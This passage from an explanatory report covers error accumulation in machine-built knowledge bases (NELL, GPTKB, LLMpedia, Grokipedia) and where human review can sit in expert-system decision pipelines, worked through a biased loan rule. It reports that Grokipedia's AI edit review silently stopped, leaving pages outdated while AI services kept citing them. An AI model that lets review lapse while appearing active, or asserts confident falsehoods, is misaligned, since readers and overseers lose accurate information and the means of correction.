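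The damage varied by category. In samples of 25, every record label was correct in all three periods, while precision for card games fell from 40 percent to 20 percent and then to zero. Spam from online casinos had filled that category with entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list", and NELL added more card games in the last period than in the first two combined.

In this run, a person spent a few minutes reviewing each batch of proposed rules and approved 92 percent of them. But the rules produced only a small share of the facts, and nobody corrected the facts.

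The researchers later added much more human correction and changed NELL so that it could drop facts. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports 85,088 corrections over the first 802 cycles, or about 1,467 a month, nearly all of which flagged wrong facts. Project members supplied most of the corrections in the first two years, and website visitors and Twitter followers supplied most of the later ones. By July 2017 NELL had about 117 million candidate facts, but it held only 3.81 million of them, about 3 percent, with high confidence.

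To test whether NELL had improved at reading, Mitchell and colleagues took 12 versions of it from different years and had each propose new facts in 31 categories and relations. They judged about 11,000 proposals by hand, leaving out any that people had given feedback on. The accuracy of NELL's most confident proposals rose over the years, so the decline of the first 67 days was not inevitable. But the researchers had also added new reading methods and new kinds of learning task, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the corrections. NELL also still made some errors, such as classifying "cloud layer" and other phrases ending in "layer" as positions in a sports team.

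### GPTKB and LLMpedia

More recent projects take facts from a language model instead of web pages. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built GPTKB this way in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They chose GPT-4o-mini as the model, wrote the prompts and picked Vannevar Bush as the single starting subject. The process worked outward from him to a depth of ten steps, much as Garrido-Merchán and Puente's program did from its root concept. It took 27 hours, cost $3,500 including trial runs, and yielded 101 million facts about 2.9 million subjects.

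A different language model checked a sample of 1,000 facts by comparing each with the top five results of a web search. It rated 31 percent of them true, 61 percent plausible, 1 percent implausible and 7 percent false, so the real precision could be anywhere from 31 to about 93 percent. Some subjects did not exist, such as a fictional "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". Others had several entries that disagreed. The river Elbe appeared under five names, with a length of 1,094 kilometers in three entries and 1,091 in two. Of 318,000 facts about who was married to whom, only 8,000 appeared in both directions, so an inference engine might find a man's wife but not the same woman's husband.

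The latest version, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), addresses the confusion over names by storing a description with every subject and having the model compare each new name with similar entries before adding it. This keeps Munich the city apart from *Munich* the film. This version is smaller, with 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million subjects, and far more accurate by the paper's measurements. Human judges rated 94.5 percent of 200 sampled facts true and 2 percent false. An automatic judge rated 92.8 percent of 1,000 facts true and 0.5 percent false.

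Some of the improvement over the first GPTKB may come from better measurement. When Hu and colleagues hid the subject's description from the automatic judge, the share of facts it rated true fell to 80 percent and the share it rated false rose to 7.7 percent, because it could no longer tell which Munich a fact was about. The human judges' figure of 2 percent false is also based on only four false facts. If that rate holds for the whole base, about 770,000 facts are false. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool that builds such a base from any model on any topic, comes with a warning that it deliberately records a model's false beliefs as well as its true ones, and that checking them requires outside evidence.

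*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) applies the same method to whole encyclopedia articles. Starting again from Vannevar Bush, GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles from memory. To audit a sample, Saeed and Razniewski split each article into up to ten claims and searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's wording could not influence the search. A language model then marked each claim as supported, refuted or undecided. For subjects that Wikipedia covered, its evidence supported 68.4 percent of claims, refuted 1.2 percent and left 30.5 percent undecided.

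| Steps from Vannevar Bush | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The table shows that the evidence does not refute more of the model's claims as it moves to obscure subjects. This is weaker than Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model does not assert more falsehoods on those subjects. In *LLMPEDIA*, a later paper, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) acknowledge that the undecided claims could be real knowledge or plausible invention. About 1.7 percent of all claims are false if the undecided ones are as reliable as the rest, and about 16 percent are false if half of the undecided ones are wrong.

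Still, nothing in these results looks like NELL's collapse, probably because the systems were designed differently. NELL retrained its programs on its own output every day, while GPT-5-mini did not change as it wrote LLMpedia. Earlier articles mainly determined which subjects came next, so an invented subject could get its own article, but a wrong date in one article did not make the next article worse.

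### Grokipedia

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. A language model from his company xAI wrote the entries. xAI has not published its method, so outsiders know little about what people set up at the start. Much of the text came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) counts 885,279 entries at launch and classes 56 percent of the articles it collected as derived from Wikipedia. Studies since then have looked at three separate faults: wrong facts, poor sourcing and political slant.

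Saeed and Razniewski ran their audit on Grokipedia's versions of the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles. When checked against Wikipedia, 1.8 percent of the claims were refuted and 19.1 percent were left undecided. For LLMpedia's articles on the same subjects, the figures were 0.8 and 13.3 percent. The comparison comes from LLMpedia's makers, and Grokipedia's articles are more than three times as long, so they may go into details that are harder to confirm. The journalism scholar Bill Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, is harsher on Grokipedia, though he credits it with finding obscure details. A long article might contain 300 claims, about five of which would be false at the 1.8 percent rate, so his headline is compatible with the audit.

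Grokipedia's sourcing is worse than Wikipedia's by most measures. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia articles that do not carry Wikipedia's license were 3.2 times as likely as the matching Wikipedia articles to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. This comparison favors Wikipedia because its own editors drew up the lists. The evidence on academic sources conflicts. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia relies on them more than Wikipedia does, while *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which compared 1,000 pairs of articles, found that Grokipedia had a lower share of them in every field, for example 14 percent against 36 percent in history and society. A poorly sourced fact can still be true, but it is harder for a reviewer to confirm.

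Two early studies, summarized in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), found Grokipedia somewhat to the right of Wikipedia, though both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians and found that the direction of the difference varies with their voting records. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia places the most conservative politicians further right and the most liberal ones further left. Its version reads as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats.

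Slant can change with little change in accuracy. Saeed and Razniewski had models write about Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia from left-leaning, neutral and conservative points of view. The left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative ones, but the accuracy of the claims that the audit could decide differed by at most 3.6 points. Checking facts one at a time would miss a slant that comes from the choice of facts and words.

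### How errors multiply

An expert system combines several facts, while an encyclopedia's reader may need only one. If a conclusion needs ten facts and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is the precision raised to the tenth power. At the 99.2 percent precision that Garrido-Merchán and Puente measured, that chance is about 92 percent. At their lower bound of 90.6 percent, it is 37 percent.

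| Precision of each fact | All 3 true | All 10 true | All 30 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | 98% | 92% | 79% |
| 94.5% (GPTKB 2.0, human judges) | 84% | 57% | 18% |
| 90.6% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 74% (NELL after 67 days) | 41% | 5% | under 0.1% |

Real systems may do better than this. Errors tend to cluster, as they did in NELL's card games, so other chains contain fewer errors than the average suggests. A conclusion can also survive a wrong fact. If the town with the heating grant records an applicant's income as 1,300 instead of 1,400, she still gets the grant. But the table shows why a precision that is fine for a reference work may be too low for a system that reasons in long chains.

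Errors can also feed back into learning. Here is a simple illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose a share *e* of new facts would be wrong even if the base contained no errors, and existing errors add *k* times the share *w* that is already wrong:

error rate of new facts = e + k × w

The share settles when new facts are wrong exactly as often as old ones, so that w = e + k × w, which gives:

w = e / (1 − k)

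If *e* is 2 percent and there is no feedback, the knowledge base stays 2 percent wrong. The wrong share settles at 4 percent when *k* is 0.5 and at 20 percent when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, it keeps rising until nearly everything is wrong.

The effect of strong feedback can take a long time to show. A base of 1,000 facts that starts 2 percent wrong, with *k* at 0.9, would still be only 11 percent wrong after growing to a million facts. An early audit could find very few errors in a base whose error rate would eventually approach 20 percent.

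NELL's record looks worse than any of these cases. After the first period, 10 percent of its facts were wrong, as were 29 percent of the facts it added in the next period. After the second period, 19 percent of all its facts were wrong, as were 43 percent of those it added in the next. The error rate among new facts rose by 14 percentage points while the rate among existing facts rose by 9, so if *e* were constant, *k* would have to be above 1. But the remaining facts were also getting harder to find, which would raise *e*, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

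When a fixed language model writes a knowledge base, *k* is probably close to zero during a single run, but it could rise from one generation to the next. Posztos points out that other AI systems consult reference works written by language models. If a future model learns a mistake from Grokipedia and repeats it in a new knowledge base, the two sources will appear to confirm each other.

### Can errors fall as the base grows?

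NELL's designers expected a larger collection to offer more chances to confirm each fact, because the web repeats most facts many times in different forms. If two methods are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong together only 1 percent of the time. More than half of NELL's accepted facts did have support from more than one method. But the cookies example shows that this benefit depends on the errors being independent. Two methods that learn from the same entry can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a fact is correct.

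Consistency checks also become more useful as a knowledge base fills up, because each category helps to rule out wrong members of the others. Mitchell and colleagues blame a lack of related categories for NELL's trouble with "machine learning author", where fewer than half of its most confident entries were correct. NELL kept adding other computer scientists, and it had no category for authors in other areas of computing that could have excluded them. But a knowledge base can also become more consistent because its errors agree with each other, since, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, a program can detect whether its facts are consistent but not whether they are true.

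More of the facts generated by stronger models can be verified. On similar sets of about 20,000 subjects, Hu and colleagues could verify 38 percent of GPT-4o-mini's facts, 69 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78 percent of GPT-4o's. All three models are now far behind the best ones. Hu and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem, and expected the errors to move to more obscure subjects. That shift would be a real improvement for a system in a well-documented field, but would help less in a field like the town's heating grant, where the rules may appear in only one local document.

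Errors in a knowledge base can decrease, but not through growth alone. Each of these remedies adds something the knowledge base did not already contain: an independent source, a constraint that people wrote, or a better-trained model. A system that learns mainly from its own entries does not get these additions.

### Facts that go out of date

A knowledge base can also become less accurate even if the system learned every rule correctly. Suppose the town raises its income limit from 1,500 to 1,600 a month. A system that still uses the old rule will refuse an applicant with 1,550 who should get the grant. The old rule doesn't contradict anything else in the base, so a consistency check won't find the error. Redundancy can make matters worse, because for a while more web pages will give the old limit than the new one.

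Accuracy figures can include outdated facts. NELL had no way to represent when a fact was true, so Carlson and colleagues counted a team's former coach as correct. The share of its facts that were still true was therefore lower than the 74 percent accuracy figure. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 claims that an automatic checker had rejected. Of these, 284 did contradict the guidelines, and the checker was wrong about 235. Another 37 followed a different version of the guidelines from the one on file, and a doctor would need to know which version was current before calling them errors.

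A language model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data. In the first GPTKB, mentions of years drop sharply after 2023. Rebuilding the base with a newer model is affordable, at a few thousand dollars. However, when Hu and colleagues repeated the same prompt about Vannevar Bush 100 times, the answers varied in length and content, so a rebuilt base may lose correct facts along with outdated ones. People would also have to carry over any corrections they had made. Updating only the facts that have changed would avoid both problems, but the system would first have to identify those facts. Hu and colleagues knew of no existing knowledge base that had managed this.

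Grokipedia readers could suggest edits, which xAI's model reviewed. In August 2026 Techdirt reported on an investigation by the legal publication Lawfare that found the reviews had stopped in April. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, first sold shares to the public on June 12. The next day, readers began suggesting that Grokipedia add this, but their edits stayed "in review" and the SpaceX page did not mention the sale. Antipov (2026), in *Grokipedia Маска тихо сломалась* ("Musk's Grokipedia has quietly broken"), put the backlog at 13,000 edits. The pages stayed online, and AI services kept using them as a source.

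## Where can human review be placed, and what does each placement catch?

Grokipedia's readers could object to a page only after it was published. An organization that runs an expert system can place human review at any stage from the choice of sources onward, or at several stages. The placement determines what reviewers see, and therefore which errors a careful reviewer could find. It also determines whether the reviewers' workload depends on the number of rules or the number of cases.

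### A loan rule to follow

Straub mentions loan screening as a use of AI and warns that learning systems can pick up correlations that break anti-discrimination law. Suppose a bank lets an expert system decide on 10,000 applications a year for small loans, half of them from women. A language model drafts a rule about unstable employment:

instability = 0.3 × gap + 0.7 × job changes

The gap is 1 if the applicant was out of work for six months or more in the past five years, and 0 otherwise. The score for job changes ranges from 0 to 1. The bank refuses the loan if the result reaches 0.5. Training on the bank's records shifts the weights to 0.8 for the gap and 0.2 for job changes, so a gap alone now leads to a refusal.

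The trained rule picks out riskier borrowers. In the records, 10 percent of borrowers with a gap defaulted, compared with 4 percent of the others. But a long parental leave also counts as a gap, and 700 of the 1,000 applicants refused under the rule each year are women. The bank may normally consider a gap, but here it is a proxy, or stand-in, for sex, which is a characteristic the law protects. In many countries the bank would have to justify such a rule or drop it.

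| Point of review | What the reviewer sees | What review can catch | What it tends to miss | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and parameters | Goal, limits, list of sources | Bad goals, outdated or one-sided sources | Faults in rules that do not exist yet | Number of sources |
| Drafted rules | Each rule in words | False, unlawful or non-causal rules | Missing rules, effects of later training | Number of rules and revisions |
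| Training data | Example cases and their answers | Wrong answers, absent groups | Correct records of an unfair pattern | Number of examples |
| Tuned weights | The weight of each condition | Conditions that training has inflated or cancelled | Wrong rules that give right answers | Number of rules and training runs |
| Every decision | One case and the proposed decision | Errors peculiar to that case | Patterns across cases | Number of cases |
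| Escalated cases | Cases the system is unsure about | Ambiguous and unusual cases | Confident errors | Number of unsure cases |
| Audit sample | A random share of past decisions | Common errors, differences between groups | Rare errors | Size of the sample |
| Appeals | Disputed cases, with new evidence | Wrong data about a person | Errors that nobody disputes | Number of appeals |

### Sources and initial parameters

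The earliest review happens before the system writes anything. The reviewer reads the goal, the limits and the list of sources, and can remove an outdated manual or add a prohibition. This takes about the same amount of work however many cases the system later decides.

*The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026) puts experts in the field in charge from this point on. The framework has four stages: specifying what the system should do, preparing its knowledge, testing it, and monitoring it in use. In the specification stage, experts set boundaries that programmers would not think of. For example, a personnel expert might insist that whenever the program gives certain interpretations of policy, even correct ones, it also advise the employee to consult a specialist.

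Preparing the knowledge adds to the experts' work before it saves them any, because the first inspection often leads to a round of updates to the organization's documents. Gren and Dobslaw also found that senior experts interpreted their organization's policies in conflicting ways. The framework requires them to resolve these conflicts in the knowledge base, so that the system does not apply one interpretation by accident.

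In *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?*, Agarwal, Amini and colleagues at IBM (2025) propose a design in which software agents would find the data, build the systems and run them. People would do little more than clarify goals, approve actions that change something, and receive results. Agarwal and colleagues concede that AI needs significant work before it can help much with turning regulations into working rules.

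At the bank, a reviewer at this stage would probably forbid the system from using an applicant's sex. That would not block the loan rule, which never refers to sex. The reviewer could also restrict the use of employment history, but would have to foresee the problem before any rule existed.

### Drafted rules

Once the language model has drafted its rules, a reviewer can read them. The design in *Development of an Adaptive Multi-Domain Artificial Intelligence System Built using Machine Learning* includes a review of the network at this point. According to Powerdrill's digest, the reviewer looks for inaccuracies, compliance violations and non-causal correlations.

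The loan rule shows why accuracy, lawfulness and causation need separate checks. A credit analyst who checks the rule for accuracy will find that employment gaps do predict defaults. A compliance reviewer who checks whether it is lawful might stop it, but only if they realize who takes long breaks from work. The causal check is the hardest. Losing a job can cause a default, while returning from parental leave may not, and the rule treats both the same.

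Reading every rule is slow, so some designs let software choose which ones people read. *SAGE* (Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the company Centific, which extracts rules from clients' guidelines for data-labeling projects. A program first checks each rule's format, then a language model scores the rule from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The system approves the rule if its lowest score is at least 4, sends it to a person if the lowest is 2 or 3, and rejects it if the lowest is 1, so a high score on one quality cannot offset a low score on another. A rule that the model inferred, instead of finding it in the document, always goes to a person.

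The system extracted 3,896 rules from 115 documents. It approved 71.4 percent of them automatically, sent 28.6 percent to people and rejected none. For one complex document, people spent 23 to 31 minutes on review, while managers estimated that the whole job would take 1,423 minutes by hand.

Sedigin and colleagues tested the scoring model against 300 labels from experts who had not seen its scores. The model and the experts agreed on 93 percent of the rules. But if the published precision and recall refer to approvals, as the proportions suggest, the model approved about 14 of the 70 or so rules that the experts would have held back. About a fifth of the doubtful rules would therefore never reach a reviewer.

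The five qualities are clarity, completeness, and whether the rule has the right audience, category and severity. They don't include lawfulness, so a filter of this kind could approve the loan rule, which is clear and complete, without any person reading it. A bank that wanted compliance review would have to add a separate test or send every rule about personal history to a lawyer.

A reviewer can also test a rule on cases. In *Agent Gym* (2026), software applies each candidate rule to a sample of cases and adds conditions if the rule matches cases it should not. Testing the trained loan rule this way would show that about 70 percent of the affected applicants were women. Testing the draft rule would show a much smaller effect, because the draft gives the gap a weight of only 0.3, which is too little to cause a refusal by itself.

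Missing rules are hard to find by reading because there is no text to object to. Sedigin and colleagues' system searches for them separately and flagged 1,040 gaps in the guidelines, each with a question for a person to answer. A search like this might have found the town's missing rule for widows, if the software had generated a question about marital status.

Reviewing a rule has the great advantage of covering every later case, provided that the system applies the rule consistently. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) measured this on 475 decisions about whether confidentiality agreements complied with a company's policies. The company's legal team had verified the right answers. When a language model decided directly from the policy text, it was right 76.1 percent of the time on a single run, but only 69.1 percent of its decisions were right in all ten runs. The *PolicyGuard*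 system turned the policies into explicit rules and used the model only to find facts in the contracts. It was right 93.4 percent of the time on a single run, and 92.1 percent of its decisions were right in all ten. Calling every clause compliant would have scored 86.5 percent, so the accuracy is less impressive than it looks, but the consistency makes reviewing the rules worthwhile.

The amount of review work depends on how often the rules change. If they changed as fast as XCON's, reviewers would have to reread about half of them every year.

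### Training data and tuned weights

A reviewer of training data sees example cases with the answers the system should learn to give. Straub warns that limited, skewed or erroneous data can teach a system invalid relationships. A reviewer can find wrong answers, notice that a group is missing, or exclude years in which clerks ignored the rules.

None of this necessarily exposes the flaw in the loan rule, because every record behind it may be correct. Suppose half of the borrowers with an employment gap had lost a job, and 16 percent of them defaulted. The other half had taken parental leave, and 4 percent of them defaulted, the same as borrowers with no gap. The overall default rate for borrowers with a gap is then the 10 percent in the records. The bank recorded only the dates of employment, so training cannot separate the two groups, and neither can a reviewer who checks the records one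 by one. A reviewer who considered what the records left out could notice that the reasons for the gaps were missing. If the bank recorded those reasons, it could use a rule about job loss that was fairer and more accurate.

Checking examples takes more work as their number grows, though a reviewer can check a sample. If a language model wrote both the rules and the examples, the reviewer also needs an outside source to compare them with.

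After training, a reviewer can inspect the weights because, as Straub points out, the facts and rules in his networks have known meanings, unlike the connections in a neural network. The weight of the employment gap has risen from 0.3 to 0.8. An applicant with a gap and no job changes scored 0.3 under the draft and got the loan, but now scores 0.8 and is refused. An applicant who changes jobs constantly scores only 0.2, so training has turned a rule about job changes into one about gaps. Software can list every rule in which a single condition has become enough to decide a case, which would give a reviewer who had accepted the draft a reason to look again.

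Reasonable-looking weights don't prove that the rules are good, since Straub's networks could give good answers even with wrong rules. In a large network, training can also spread a change over dozens of rules, with none changing enough to be noticed. The work of review grows with the number of rules and training runs, and again does not depend on the number of cases.

### Every decision before it takes effect

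In the most familiar arrangement, a person reviews each case and approves or changes the proposed decision. This reviewer sees details that a reviewer at an earlier stage could not, such as a mistyped income or a letter explaining that the applicant spent the year caring for a new baby.

But a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot see the pattern. The bank refuses 14 percent of women and 6 percent of men because of a gap, and no single file contains either figure. Each refusal follows correctly from the rule, and the rule predicts defaults.

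In September 2026 Meta described an AI agent for compliance assessments that divides this kind of review into steps. The agent stops at set checkpoints and shows its intermediate reasoning to an expert, who can confirm it, correct it or redirect the analysis. An early mistake then does less damage, because later steps do not build on it, but the checkpoints mean more interruptions per case. Agarwal and colleagues' design reduces interruptions by requiring approval only for actions that change something. At the bank, the system could calculate a score without approval but would need it to refuse a loan.

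Whether a review is worth its cost depends on four quantities: the chance that the decision is wrong (p), the loss if it is (L), the chance that the reviewer catches the error (c) and the cost of the review (r). Review pays if:

p × L × c > r

Suppose the system proposes to approve a loan. A wrong approval costs the bank 5,000, a reviewer catches 60 percent of wrong approvals, and a review costs 40. If the chance of error is 2 percent, the expected saving is 0.02 × 5,000 × 0.6 = 60, which is more than the review costs. At 1 percent, the expected saving is only 30, so review loses money. Review breaks even when the chance of error is about 1.3 percent.

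Reviewers also overturn some decisions that were right. If q is the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct decision and M is the loss when that happens, the condition becomes:

p × L × c > r + (1 − p) × q × M

Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 2 percent of the good loans they see, and each of these would have earned the bank 1,500. If the system's error rate is also 2 percent, the right-hand side is 40 + 0.98 × 0.02 × 1,500 = 69.4. The saving is still 60, so review no longer pays, and the error rate at which it starts to pay rises to about 2.3 percent. A small tendency to overturn correct decisions matters because most decisions are correct. The value of c is also uncertain, since it depends on how readily reviewers accept the system's proposals.

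The formula's result depends on what the bank counts as an error. If the bank counts only defaults, then refusing a reliable borrower is never an error, and reviewing refusals will never appear worthwhile. The loss has to include what the applicant loses and what the bank may owe if the refusal was unlawful.

The same reasoning explains why reviewing rules is so much cheaper than reviewing cases. Suppose a rule has a 1 percent chance of being unlawful and affects 1,000 applicants a year at a cost of 500 each, and a lawyer has a 60 percent chance of spotting the problem. Reviewing the rule once saves an expected 0.01 × 1,000 × 500 × 0.6 = 3,000, which would pay for a good deal of a lawyer's time. Divided among the 1,000 cases, that saving is 3 per case, far less than the 40 it costs to review each one.

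### Escalated cases

The chance of error usually varies from case to case, so an organization can save money by reviewing only the doubtful ones. Suppose 100 of the bank's 10,000 decisions are wrong. Using the same figures as before and leaving out wrongly overturned decisions, reviewing all of them costs 400,000 and saves 300,000. If 60 of the errors fall in 1,000 doubtful cases, reviewing only those cases costs 40,000 and saves 180,000, though reviewers catch 36 errors instead of 60.

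In escalation, the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it, usually when its confidence is below a set threshold.

Mehta (2025), in *Reflexive Composition*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Trento, uses thresholds to control what enters a knowledge base. A language model extracts facts from documents and gives each one a confidence score. The system accepts a fact automatically if the score is at least 0.85 and the source is trusted, and sends scores between 0.6 and 0.85 to a person. The thesis is inconsistent about lower scores, which the published algorithm rejects but the text elsewhere sends to experts for detailed analysis. Mehta tried the design in three fields:

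| Case study | Facts extracted | Accepted automatically | Sent to a person | Kept in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events | 420 | 260 | 110 | 370 |
| Code security | 380 | 210 | 120 | 330 |
| Medicine | 460 | 290 | 130 | 410 |
| Total | 1,260 | 760 | 360 | 1,110 |

In the first two fields, the number of facts kept equals the number accepted automatically plus the number sent to a person. In medicine, it is ten fewer. Reviewers therefore seem to have removed at most ten of the 360 facts they reviewed, although they may have corrected others. Either the thresholds sent them many facts that were fine, or they approved facts too readily. Another 140 facts were neither accepted automatically nor sent to a person, so the system presumably rejected them automatically.

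Mehta also reports that the process wrongly rejects 10.9 percent of valid facts. Ten human rejections are too few to account for that rate, so most of the wrongly rejected facts were probably among the automatic rejections, which nobody reviewed. A threshold that discards doubtful material to save work can therefore discard true facts too.

The human effort was 0.8 expert-hours per 100 facts, compared with 3.2 for building a knowledge base by hand. Mehta describes similar savings in student projects as indicative only and calls for controlled experiments.

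A confidence threshold fails when the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The bank might have a person review every application that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the drafted weights, some applicants with a gap would fall in that range. After training, everyone with a gap scores at least 0.8 and everyone without one scores at most 0.2, so no applications go to a reviewer. The empty queue makes it look as if the system has become reliable. The town's refusal of the widow was similar, since the rules gave a clear answer and nothing marked the case as uncertain.

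Mehta's study of code security gives an example of how such confidence can arise. An outdated Python function, cgi.escape, can leave websites open to attack. By Mehta's account, it appears three to four times as often in training data as its safer replacement, html.escape. A language model tends to suggest whatever was most common in its training data, so it may suggest the wrong function with high confidence. The remedy was to give the model knowledge that security experts had checked. On a 100-point measure of avoiding insecure and outdated code, the model scored 54.5 alone, 74.6 with the checked knowledge in its prompt, and 81.7 with the full system. Most of the gain came from reviewing the knowledge, which does not depend on how confident the model is in its answers.

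Escalation can also depend on triggers other than confidence, such as a conflict with a trusted source. In Mehta's example, the system had extracted from early news reports that Donald Trump died at a rally in July 2024. An official press release contradicted this, so the system sent the claim to a person, who corrected it to a minor ear injury. Meta's agent escalates when the evidence supports more than one defensible reading. The bank could escalate every refusal that is based on a single fact, which would send a reviewer the cases of all 1,000 applicants with a gap.

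The system also needs a default for doubtful cases. *Agent Gym* sets thresholds of 90 percent for violations and 70 percent for ambiguous cases, and treats ambiguous cases as compliant. This avoids false accusations and keeps the workload down, but a violation that looks ambiguous goes uncaught.

### Audit sampling

In audit sampling, people review a random share of decisions after the system has made them, so they cannot prevent the errors they find. However, the sample includes decisions to which the system assigned high confidence, so reviewers can find errors that a confidence threshold would miss.

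Finding no errors in a sample does not mean that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

p ≈ 3 / n

If the auditor finds no errors in a sample of 300 decisions, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 1 percent, or 100 errors in the bank's 10,000 decisions. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, the auditor would need to check 3,000 decisions and find no errors.

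Even a large sample can miss rare errors. Suppose an error affects one decision in 1,000 and the bank audits 10 percent of its 10,000 decisions. The chance that the sample contains at least one case is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the auditor recognizes only 60 percent of errors, the chance of finding one falls to about 45 percent. The chance of including an error depends more on the number of decisions audited than on the percentage. A smaller bank that audits 10 percent of 1,000 decisions has less than a 10 percent chance of including such a case.

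An audit that finds no errors can also miss a high error rate in a small group. If a sample of 1,000 heating grants contains no errors but includes only 20 widowed applicants, the error rate for widowed applicants could still be as high as 14 percent. The town can sample more decisions from small groups, or more decisions made under recently changed rules.

The loan rule applies often enough that a sample of 1,000 applications would contain about 100 of its refusals. An auditor who checked them one at a time would find that the system had applied the rule correctly every time. The problem appears only when the auditor compares groups. About 70 of 500 women and 30 of 500 men would have been refused because of a gap, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In a sample of 100, the figures would be about 7 of 50 and 3 of 50, which could easily be due to chance. The auditor also needs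 to know each applicant's sex, so the bank has to keep that information for audits even if the system is not allowed to use it for decisions.

An audit that compares decisions with later events also misses wrongful refusals, because the bank can see which approved borrowers default but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Once the rule excludes everyone with a gap, the bank stops collecting the evidence that could show the rule was too harsh. It could approve a small random share of these applicants and track whether they repay, accepting some extra defaults.

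### Appeals by those affected

In an appeal, the person affected asks for a decision to be reconsidered, a right some laws guarantee. Reviewers look only at the disputed cases. If one in twenty of the refused applicants with a gap appeals, the bank reviews 50 cases instead of 10,000.

An applicant who disputes a refusal can give the reviewer information that the system never had, such as that the income on file belongs to someone else or that the gap in her work history was parental leave. But she has to know why the bank refused her, and the bank could send her the system's explanation. A letter that mentions only "insufficient creditworthiness" gives her nothing specific to dispute.

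Appeals give a biased picture of a system's errors. Nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received, and people with little time, money or confidence may not appeal against a wrongful refusal. A low number of appeals may mean that the decisions are good or that the procedure is hard to use.

Appeals can also correct individual cases without correcting the system. Suppose 35 women appeal and the bank grants all of them their loans. If a different officer handles each case, the bank goes on using the same rule to refuse women who do not appeal. It would notice the problem sooner if it recorded which rule led to each overturned decision, because the records would show 35 reversals under the same rule.

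### From a correction to a better rule

Someone still has to turn a correction into a change in the knowledge base without breaking anything else. Meta has automated much of this work. Its agent reasons from more than 200 knowledge files and follows procedures stored in separate files. When an expert corrects the agent, software checks whether the agent could have reached the right answer from its knowledge files. The error is in the procedure if it could, and in the knowledge if the files lacked the answer. If the experts disagree, the question goes back to them.

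Software agents then draft the smallest edit that should solve the problem. Another agent, which has no access to the reasons for the edit, looks for contradictions and other damage. The system reruns the original case and a set of test questions before an expert reviews the edit. Once the expert approves it, the original case joins the test set, so later edits must preserve the correction.

Meta reports that after six weeks of development its experts found the agent's output useful almost all the time. Assessments that had taken days took minutes, and no edit made the agent worse on its tests. Meta does not say how many assessments or corrections there were, or name the compliance field. The tests could detect regressions only on the questions in the test set.

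Gren and Dobslaw's framework builds up its tests in a similar way, but experts do more of the work. A system typically goes through three to five rounds of testing and revision before the experts are satisfied. After launch, they make regular spot-checks, and each problem they find becomes a new test. So far Gren and Dobslaw have run only early tests of the framework itself. They also report a shortage of people who have both expertise in the field and the ability to manage a set of software tests.

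Tests of this kind can also keep a bad rule in place. Suppose the bank built its test set from past decisions that reviewers had confirmed one at a time. The set would contain many refusals of applicants with a gap, all marked as correct. If a lawyer later asked the bank to remove the rule, the new version would fail those tests, and someone would have to change the answers in the test set before the bank could make the correction.

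## How well do human reviewers catch a system's errors?

The calculations for the bank assumed that a reviewer catches 60 percent of wrong decisions and overturns 2 percent of correct ones. Those figures were invented for the example. Researchers have measured reviewers' performance in fields such as medicine and education, and it is often worse.

### People and machines together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In over 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input.

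Vaccaro and colleagues express differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

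Both outcomes occurred in one set of experiments that used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to overrule the machine than people who are bad at it. They also found that showing people an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference on average. This casts doubt on the idea that expert systems are easier to check because they give readable reasons.

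AI has improved a lot since mid-2023, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. But an organization needs to test both options to know which is better. These experiments also measured only what the researchers chose to score.

### Trials with planted errors

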